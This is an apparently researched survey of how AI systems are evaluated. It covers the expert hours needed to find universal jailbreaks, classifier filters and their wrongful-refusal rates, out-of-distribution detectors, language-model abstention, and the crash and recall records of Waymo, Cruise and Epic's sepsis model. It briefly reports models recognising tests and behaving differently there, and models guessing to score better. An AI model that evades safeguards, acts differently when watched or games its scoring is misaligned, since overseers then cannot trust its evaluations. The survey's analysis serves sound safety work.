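The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards on leading commercial models by measuring how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of harmful request, the newer model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as about 10 minutes for the older model and 7 hours for the newer one. AISI's team of attackers, which Xander Davies leads, had by then defeated the safeguards of every system it tested.

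The improvement was uneven. The team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to get it to comply with other harmful requests. Models with openly published parameters were 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. One likely reason is that anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer's filters.

As with KataGo, greater general skill did not by itself make the models robust. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies attributes the progress to developers' investment in safeguards, such as separate filters and additional training.

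The evidence from 2026 does not clearly show this trend continuing. In February, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had taken about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is close to the seven hours from 2025, but the two figures may be for different kinds of request, and the attackers had more experience and better tools by 2026.

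Expert hours are an imperfect measure of protection. If an attacker spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, the work comes to about 25 seconds per person. But a company can watch for repeated attempts, suspend accounts and fix a jailbreak once it becomes known. A laboratory test that permits unlimited attempts omits these protections, so it may underestimate how hard it would be to attack the live service.

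Models also often recognise tests and may behave differently in them, which weakens any inference from tests to real use.

### The cost in wrongly refused requests

A robustness figure means little without the rate of wrong refusals, because a filter can block every attack by refusing every request, which makes it useless. Anthropic published both figures for a filter against requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). In automated tests, the filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of ordinary user traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

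An earlier version of the filter had withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers without a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. That test was therefore evidence about a stricter filter than the one Anthropic wanted to use. When Anthropic opened the improved version to the public in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

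Refusals have since become rarer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that a later design refused 0.05% of real traffic. Even at this rate, wrongful refusals can far outnumber correct ones when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 0.05% of the others will refuse about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops.

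The problem is worse for subjects such as hacking, where a security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question. A filter strict enough to stop the criminal would also obstruct the engineer. This is probably one reason why safeguards are strongest in narrow areas such as biological weapons.

Developers can also delay a release when they are not satisfied with their safeguards. How much a delay achieves depends on the standard the misuse filters must meet first. A useful standard would state how much effort by expert attackers the filters must withstand and how many harmless requests they may refuse. The developer would have to set it in advance, as in a change control plan. The final test should also use attackers who did not help develop the filters. Otherwise the filters may improve only against familiar attacks, as KataGo did.

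## Experiments with corrupted and unfamiliar inputs

A network can also fail without an attack, for example when snow covers a road sign, a camera slips out of focus, a hospital buys a new scanner, or an animal appears that was not in the training photographs. Researchers measure how far accuracy falls on such inputs and how often a detector detects them.

### Artificial damage to photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test for corrupted images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. Researchers should not train networks on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well networks handle corruptions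 that were not in their training data.

The score compares a network with AlexNet, from 2012. For each corruption, the tester adds up the network's error rates at the five severities and divides by AlexNet's total, then averages the 15 results. ResNet-50, from 2015, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs but 77% as many on corrupted ones, so its improvement was smaller on corrupted photographs.

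Image corruption still causes many errors in more recent tests. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied five of these corruptions to images of runways seen from a landing aircraft. Their small network, suited to onboard computers, made an error on 20% of clean images, 29% of images with the thickest fog, 62% with the strongest defocus and 82% with the strongest noise.

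Training on randomly altered images improves robustness only modestly. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), one such method, AugMix, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5% on a mixture of ordinary, corrupted, stylised and newly collected photographs. Models such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, are generally less affected by changes in an image's appearance.

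### New hospitals, cameras and regions

Artificial corruptions are easy to control, but real changes are often more complicated. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets whose data come from different places, times or groups of people. In one, a network learns to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is then tested on slides from another. A second has 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras, with separate cameras for training and testing. In a third, a network that identifies land use from satellite images was 55.3% accurate in the Americas but 32.8% accurate in Africa.

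On all ten WILDS datasets, networks with standard training did substantially worse on the shifted data, and the methods then available for handling shifts did not eliminate the drop. However, Koh and colleagues deliberately chose shifts that reduced performance and left out others that made little difference, including a change of location in a driving dataset. WILDS is therefore good evidence that ordinary changes can seriously reduce performance, but it does not measure how often they do.

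### Predicting accuracy after a change

If only the mix of familiar cases changes, engineers can calculate the new accuracy from the old tests, provided they have a separate accuracy for each group. An overall average hides the differences between groups. With the satellite figures, an even split between the Americas and Africa would give an accuracy of 44%. This calculation doesn't work for a new hospital that supplied no test data.

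It is often easier to predict which of several models will do best on unfamiliar data than how much accuracy each will lose. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did best on the original photographs still tended to do best on the new ones. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar data closely predicted accuracy on shifted data across many models and kinds of shift, including the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS. The relationship was weaker for the WILDS tumour slides and for some artificial corruptions.

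Networks that make fewer errors on clean photographs do not always do better on the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C. ResNet-18 made more errors than VGG-19 on clean photographs (30.2% compared with 27.6%) but had a better corruption score (84.7 compared with 88.9, where lower is better and AlexNet scores 100). Even when the ranking stays the same, engineers need labelled examples from the new setting to measure the drop in accuracy.

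### Robustness to attacks and to accidents

An attack test looks for the worst change within a small radius, while a corruption test measures average performance over changes not designed to cause errors. Success in one therefore doesn't guarantee success in the other, though they overlap somewhat. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already defeated, still made a network's answers much steadier under small everyday changes such as tilting an image or altering its brightness.

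Dong Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training made networks more robust to noise and many kinds of blur but less robust to fog and altered contrast. They attribute this to the networks relying less on fine detail, which noise disrupts, and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and contrast changes alter. Engineers therefore have to test a system in fog if it needs to work there.

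### Three detectors

Since accuracy can fall without warning, many systems include a detector for out-of-distribution inputs. The unlearnability theorem shows that no detector trained only on familiar data can catch every kind of unfamiliar input, but a detector may catch many. Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, which engineers often set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

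The simplest score is the network's own confidence. The network turns its output s for each label into a probability by dividing eˢ by the sum of eˢ over all the labels. Outputs of 5, 1 and 0 give a highest probability of 98%, while outputs of 2, 1.5 and 1 give only 51%. The detector raises an alarm if the highest probability is too low. It can miss unfamiliar inputs because the probabilities always add up to 100% across the known labels. For example, the post office's digit reader may give a letter B a 99% probability of being an 8.

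Another detector measures distance from the training data, using the network's features, the numbers that one of its internal layers produces. The best-known version uses the Mahalanobis distance:

1. Run the training images through the network and record their features.
2. Calculate the average features for each label, how much each feature varies around those averages, and which features vary together.
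3. For a new image, measure the distance to each label's average in units of that variation.
4. Raise an alarm if even the smallest distance is above the threshold.

If features A and B vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10, an image that differs from the average by 5 in feature A is five standard deviations away, while one that differs by 10 in feature B is only one standard deviation away. The detector fails if the network's features don't capture what makes the image unfamiliar.

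For the last detector, engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, and raise an alarm when their answers differ. Suppose the average probabilities for a digit are 50% for 1 and 50% for 7. If every network gives 50% to each, the matching answers suggest that the digit is ambiguous, perhaps because it is smudged. If half the networks give nearly 100% to 1 and the other half give nearly 100% to 7, the image is probably unlike their training data.

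A common measure of disagreement among the networks is the uncertainty of their average answer minus the average uncertainty of their individual answers. With two possible answers, it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits when every network gives both answers equal probability, and 1 − 0 = 1 bit when half the networks put all the probability on one answer and half put it all on the other. Running several networks takes several times as much computation as running one, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Methods that need less computation vary the parameters of one trained network. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that one of these, the Laplace approximation, gave very accurate confidence levels on the wildlife photographs in WILDS but did worse on satellite and cell images.

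### How well the detectors work

The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. The original benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), separates near cases, which differ from the training data only in what they show, from far cases, which also look different. For a network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle, a photograph of a bottle is a near case and a handwritten digit is a far one.

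Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods. The table gives AUROC for four that work on a single trained network.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
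| ASH (discards most feature values first) | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

None of the four methods was best on every dataset. ASH did best on ImageNet but worst on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. Near cases were harder throughout, though for ImageNet this is partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets into near and far by how well the detectors did on them.

In 2023, the best ImageNet result on near cases was 82.2%, from ASH combined with AugMix. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP to compare each photograph with the names of the known classes and with 2,000 other words or phrases. This method reached the same 82.2% on near cases, and 96.7% on far ones. No method in the paper's comparison exceeded 83% on near cases, so there seems to have been little progress on this benchmark in three years.

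Most detectors also confuse a damaged image with an unfamiliar object. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and stylised photographs of known objects and counted them as familiar, the confidence detector's AUROC on near cases fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A snowy photograph of a dog would often cause an alarm even if the network could still recognise the dog.

Results on everyday photographs may not carry over to specialised fields. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 23 detectors of unfamiliar inputs on everyday, medical and industrial images. The detector based on the network's confidence averaged 81% on everyday images but 58% on medical ones. It scored 40% on video from inside the body, which means the network was usually more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones.

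Their own detector, PRISM, averaged 90% on everyday images, 95% on medical ones and 97% on industrial ones. It combines features from early and late layers because the most useful layer differs between fields. It then multiplies two numbers: the Mahalanobis distance along the main directions in which familiar images vary, and the size of the part of the image's features that lies outside those directions.

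These figures also depend on the set-up. Krumpl and colleagues report an average of 89.8% for the ordinary Mahalanobis detector on ImageNet, far above both of Zhang and colleagues' results. Krumpl and colleagues' average includes a third group of extreme cases, but even a perfect score on that group would raise Zhang and colleagues' average to only 77%. The rest of the difference probably comes from how each team trained the network or configured the detector.

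### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is outside the envelope, and a detector catches 95% of these while raising false alarms on 5% of the others. Among a million inputs, it would catch 95 of the 100 outside the envelope but raise 49,995 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 530 would be real. The assumed 95% detection rate is also generous. With false alarms on 5% of familiar images, PRISM caught an average of about 76% of unfamiliar ones in Krumpl and colleagues' main comparison of its settings.

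The detector is still informative, because only 1 in 190,000 of the inputs it accepts is outside the envelope. But it is hard to decide how the system should respond to an alarm. A car that checks ten images a second would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. If each one triggered an emergency stop, the car would be useless and would endanger the traffic behind it. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01% with no drop in the detection rate.

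Requiring three alarms in a row would help if errors were independent from one image to the next. The false alarm rate would fall to 0.0125%, the detection rate would fall to 86%, and about 41% of alarms would be real. But successive images are very similar, so if low sun causes one false alarm, it will probably cause many.

The fallback therefore has to be mild enough to use often. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about 526 times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false one. Slowing down slightly or consulting another sensor might meet that condition, but a full stop on a motorway might not. A system can reserve the switching design's disruptive fallback for stronger evidence.

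### Measured conditions and unfamiliar images

A monitor can also check measurable conditions, such as visibility, speed or altitude, against written limits. Engineers can verify such a monitor like ordinary software, and an alarm shows the operator which limit was crossed. But the monitor needs a sensor for each condition, so it will miss a dirty lens if nothing measures dirt. A detector for unfamiliar images might detect the dirt but can't determine whether it matters.

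Dario and colleagues combined three checks for their runway detector. The first compared the aircraft's position and angles with the limits of a normal landing approach. The second compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with those of the training images. The third compared values inside the network with those it had produced when its output was correct.

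The table gives the results on 2,212 uncorrupted images, calculated from the published figures. Rejecting a given share of images at random would catch the same share of errors.

| Check | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | 21% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% |
| Values inside the network | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 41% | 48% |

Only the check on the network's internal values did much better than chance. Together, the three checks unnecessarily rejected 31% of all images, and the network was still wrong on 18% of the images they accepted, compared with 20% without any checks. Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks reject too many good images for safety-critical use. The position check is also meant to keep the system within its stated envelope, whether or not the network is right outside it.

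The checks complemented one another on corrupted images. The position check could not detect corruption, because corruption left the recorded position unchanged. With the strongest noise, the check on image properties rejected every image, while the check on internal values caught only 6% of the errors. But the image check missed most errors under moderate frosted-glass blur, and in the thickest fog it rejected two thirds of all images even though the network had read them correctly.

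An envelope derived from records can be too narrow as well. Christensen and colleagues tested their method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true envelopes were known. More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted were inside the true envelope. But at a threshold designed to exclude 10% of new records, it accepted just 59% of the test conditions inside one true envelope and 46% of those inside the other. The new records resembled the old ones, whereas the test conditions included large regions that no recorded encounter had reached. A monitor based on this envelope would therefore raise many alarms in conditions that are permitted but rarely recorded.

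In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) worked backwards from a hazard in automated valet parking, such as hitting a hidden pedestrian, to the conditions that could cause it, including fog, rain, poor light and speed. Their design uses a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to combine measurements of these conditions with the object detector's uncertainty. The network estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

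They also used simulated drives to refine the limits automatically, but a person needs to check the resulting rules. For the same set of light, fog and sun conditions, one rule excludes every speed above 43.8 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.6 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. These rules contradict each other, and it would be hard to explain why a car is safe at 60 km/h but unsafe at 50.

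### Whether language models know their limits

A language model can raise the equivalent of an alarm by responding "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models to estimate the probability that their own answers were correct. Large models' estimates were fairly accurate on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, but these predictions became less reliable on new kinds of task.

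Some questions have no good answer, such as a word problem that leaves out a necessary number. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of such questions in their benchmark, AbstentionBench. Larger models were little better at abstaining, or declining to answer, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average.

Part of the cause may be how developers score models. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that most tests give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses scores higher. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model had slightly higher accuracy, but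 GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time when it answered, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

Both models are now old, but the scoring problem applies to any model. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A medical service might need a much larger penalty than a quiz, so a developer should measure abstention separately for each use.

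## Crash rates, recalls and other records of deployed systems

Once a system is in use, engineers can count its failures on real inputs instead of guessing which inputs it will meet. The largest public record of this kind is Waymo's. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

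| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

### How Waymo calculates the comparison

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that the road-safety regulator NHTSA requires from all operators of automated cars. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault, but exclude those in which nothing touched the Waymo car. Waymo relies on police reports to identify serious injuries, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

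The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates, and they count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company knows only its own cars' mileage, so the fair comparison is crashed vehicles per mile.

Waymo makes two adjustments that raise the human rates. It gives more weight to busy areas, where robotaxis do most of their driving and people crash more. Waymo (2025) reports that this raised the human rate by 29% for injury crashes and 18% for airbag crashes when the company introduced it in 2024. Waymo also allows for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Both adjustments are reasonable, but even without them, the human injury rate would be roughly 3.77 × 0.68 / 1.29, or 2.0 per million miles, which is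 still three times Waymo's.

Other choices probably make Waymo look worse. The human rate for serious injuries is not corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo also does not adjust for time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and Waymo says its cars drive about four times more overnight miles, proportionally, than the average person, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

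The published rates imply that Waymo's cars were in three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, two in the San Francisco area and one in Phoenix. At the human rate, there would have been about 58. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals by treating crashes as independent random events. On that assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over the same distance is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Even 8.8 would be 85% below the human rate.

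The evidence from single cities can be much weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet just as safe would have a 15% chance of having none.

### Outside studies

Waymo publishes its data, and its method has appeared in peer-reviewed papers written largely by its own employees. Outsiders have also prompted corrections. Waymo credits two, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, with prompting some of the changes in an October 2024 release, which added several injury crashes to its count.

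Human crash rates include people driving old cars without modern safety features, a common objection to comparing them with Waymo's. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Swiss Re isn't fully independent, but insurance claims are a different source of data from crash reports, and both show lower rates for Waymo.

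An overall average can still hide conditions in which automated cars do badly. In 2024, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida published a comparison of crashes involving automated cars from several companies with similar crashes involving human drivers. The automated cars did better in most conditions, but their risk was about five times that of human drivers at dawn and dusk and about twice as high in turns. The study lacked the mileage driven in each condition, so the difference may partly reflect when and where the cars were driving. Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

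### Deaths and software versions

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, because it considers the mileage too small. Its cars have driven just under 275 million miles, the distance they would have to cover without a death to support a claim that they are no worse than human drivers. But people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit him.

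Neither Waymo seems to have caused the death in its crash, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, compared with the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. With 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 2.3. If these were the only two deaths, the fleet would need a total of about 578 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human one, and any more deaths would raise that figure. The comparison is also rough because the human figure counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and covers every kind of US road.

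The 271.3 million miles also combine all the software versions Waymo has used. The company argues that splitting the total by version would leave too few miles for each, and that recent versions account for most of the distance. At the fleet's reported pace of 4 million miles a week, one version would need 69 weeks to reach 275 million.

The rate of serious-injury crashes is easier to test. The human rate is 0.21 per million miles, so by the rule of three, about 14 million miles without such a crash would show that a version is no worse than human drivers. The fleet drives that far in less than four weeks. Waymo could therefore publish useful results for a major version that it kept unchanged for a month, but not for weekly updates.

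The combined record gives little evidence that the software is getting safer. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer at 220 million. The latest figure is 95%. If the human crash rate stayed about the same, all three figures are consistent with three crashes in the first 170 million miles and none in the 100 million since. But even at the earlier rate, there was a 17% chance of driving another 100 million miles without a serious crash.

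### Floods and closed freeways in 2026

Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison gives no evidence about how well the cars drive on them. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*).

The first recall of 2026 concerned floods. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May, the company changed the cars' "approved scope of operation" the same day. It used weather restrictions and map changes to keep them off faster roads when flooding was likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

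On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

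Waymo again restricted freeway driving, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. It updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car if it might be inside one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports, citing the federal filing, that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that a construction crew had closed with cones.

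*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV also cited an incident in which a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway. The following week, Waymo announced that it had stopped freeway driving in all its other markets.

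On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). For now, Waymo is keeping the vehicles off freeways as a remedy. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the vehicles' entries into closed freeway lanes caused no collisions or injuries. A second recall filed that day followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already completed a software update for that problem.

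### Limits that a car can and cannot enforce

Waymo first responded to the flood, and to the freeway entries in April, May and November, by narrowing the operating envelope. Engineers can do this quickly, before they understand the cause, but a limit works only if the system can detect whether it is within it. Freeways are easy to exclude because they are on the map and do not move, while closed lanes are much harder. A crew can close a lane in minutes, and the car then has to recognise the cones, which it failed to do in these incidents. Weather limits fall in between, since forecasts can give some warning of a flood.

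In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argued in June that Waymo had three times kept driving after a quick fix, and that the same kind of problem had then returned. He concluded that temporary operating restrictions are hard to make work because no company can track every hazard in real time. The first fix may have worked for the failure it addressed, since Waymo's cars entered the construction zones in different ways, past ramp signs in Phoenix and between cones in the Bay Area. But the 11 entries that autumn came after a full recall and a software update, which supports Koopman's doubts.

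One of Koopman's three examples was Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and filed a recall the next month. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations had happened after it. Narrowing the operating envelope to prevent these violations would require the cars to avoid many ordinary streets whenever children travel to or from school.

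A new California rule gives some control over automated cars' operating envelope to local emergency officials, who know where the danger is. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says that these officials can declare a temporary zone that automated cars must not enter, and must leave if already inside. This could help in a flood or a fire, but the rule is for emergencies, so crews doing routine roadworks would still depend on the cars to recognise their cones.

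### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with its repeated entries into closed lanes. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November. It entered closed lanes 11 times in that period, or roughly once per 2 million miles. None of these entries injured anyone, so they add nothing to the injury rate.

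Even a substantial risk to workers would barely have changed Waymo's overall rate of serious crashes. If each of the 11 entries had a 1% chance of seriously injuring a worker, they would cause 0.11 serious crashes on average, compared with about 4.8 for human drivers over 23 million miles. Waymo's rate would rise by 0.005 per million miles, to less than a tenth of the human rate.

The average crash rate is the right figure for deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries in a city, but it is not much use to a road crew working behind cones, whose risk depends on what the cars do at closed lanes. Regulators can also act on a known failure before it injures anyone, as California did, rather than wait until enough workers have been hurt to affect the crash rate.

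### Many cars failing together

The freeway entries often came in groups, with seven cars on 18 May and three on 9 November. All the cars run similar software, so a situation that one car handles badly is likely to cause the same error in others nearby. This happened on a larger scale during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when many robotaxis stalled at dark signals at once.

A failure rate per car does not show the risk of many cars failing at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each has a 1% chance of getting stuck each day. If they fail independently, about ten get stuck each day and almost never more than 25. If they all depend on the same signal or service, the city might have 99 days with no stuck cars and then one day with 1,000. The average is ten a day in both cases, but 1,000 stuck cars are far harder to clear from junctions than ten, especially if ambulances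 need to get through.

Crash rates also leave out stalled cars unless something hits them. To estimate the risk of a fleet-wide failure, engineers have to count events that affect many cars at once, such as power cuts, network failures and faulty updates. A city may have only a few of these a year, so millions of miles of driving can provide very little evidence about them.

One advantage of shared software is that a successful fix reaches every car. After the power cut, Waymo said it was giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. The next large outage will test that change much better than ordinary driving does.

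### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

Waymo's cars stalled because their fallback was to wait. A robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had a different fallback, which seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software misread the crash as a collision with the side of the car, and its programmed response was to pull over, so it drove another 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman trapped underneath.

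Pulling over is often the right response to a minor collision, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard, but it is safe only if nobody is under or directly in front of the car. The software moved the car without establishing this, and it chose the wrong response because it misclassified the collision. In a Simplex design, the proof that the fallback is safe would also have to cover states after a crash, when sensors may be damaged or blocked.

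Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like the one in October 2023. In the recall filing, it estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so a clean record up to October 2023 would have been weak evidence that the cars' original response to such a crash was safe.

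California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, partly because the DMV said the company had not disclosed the dragging when it first described the crash. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to a California State Assembly paper. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

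### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

Failures can be much harder to see in medicine. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, developed a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculates a risk score from data such as vital signs, test results and drug orders, and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic trained it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The company reported an AUROC of 76% to 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

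Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside Epic had published a large test of it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and found an AUROC of 63%. They also counted its alarms at a threshold within Epic's recommended range:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 |

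The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. Many of the correct alarms were of little use because doctors had already started treatment. Only 183 of the 843 correct alarms were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so the hospital would have had about 38 alarms for each patient whose treatment an alarm might have improved.

Epic objected that hospitals should adjust the model before using it, and that the study had not allowed for this. A threshold that misses fewer cases usually causes more false alarms, and changing it doesn't affect the AUROC. The gap more likely arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic's definition relied partly on billing records and on when doctors began treatment. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could reflect only that a doctor already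 suspected sepsis.

The model was also sensitive to changes in hospital conditions. When COVID-19 reached 24 hospitals in 2020, the share of patients who triggered alerts each day rose from 9% to 21%, although the hospitals had fewer patients. Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off. COVID-19 can cause fever, fast breathing and other signs that resemble sepsis, and Epic had trained the model on patients from several years before the pandemic.

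In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model with a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. A 2024 study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, examined the original version on more than 77,000 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 62% when they used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did little better than guessing.

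These results do not apply to the new version. Training it locally should help it fit each hospital's patients, but it also gives each hospital a different model, so good results at one hospital are only weak evidence about the model at another. A hospital that retrains the model therefore has to test it on its own later patients.

### What the records leave out

A patient whom the model misses can be harder to notice than a car crash, because the patient may look like any other until someone checks. Wong and colleagues found the 1,709 missed cases only because they also examined the hospital stays without an alarm. A hospital that reviewed only the alarms would have found the false alarms but none of the missed cases.

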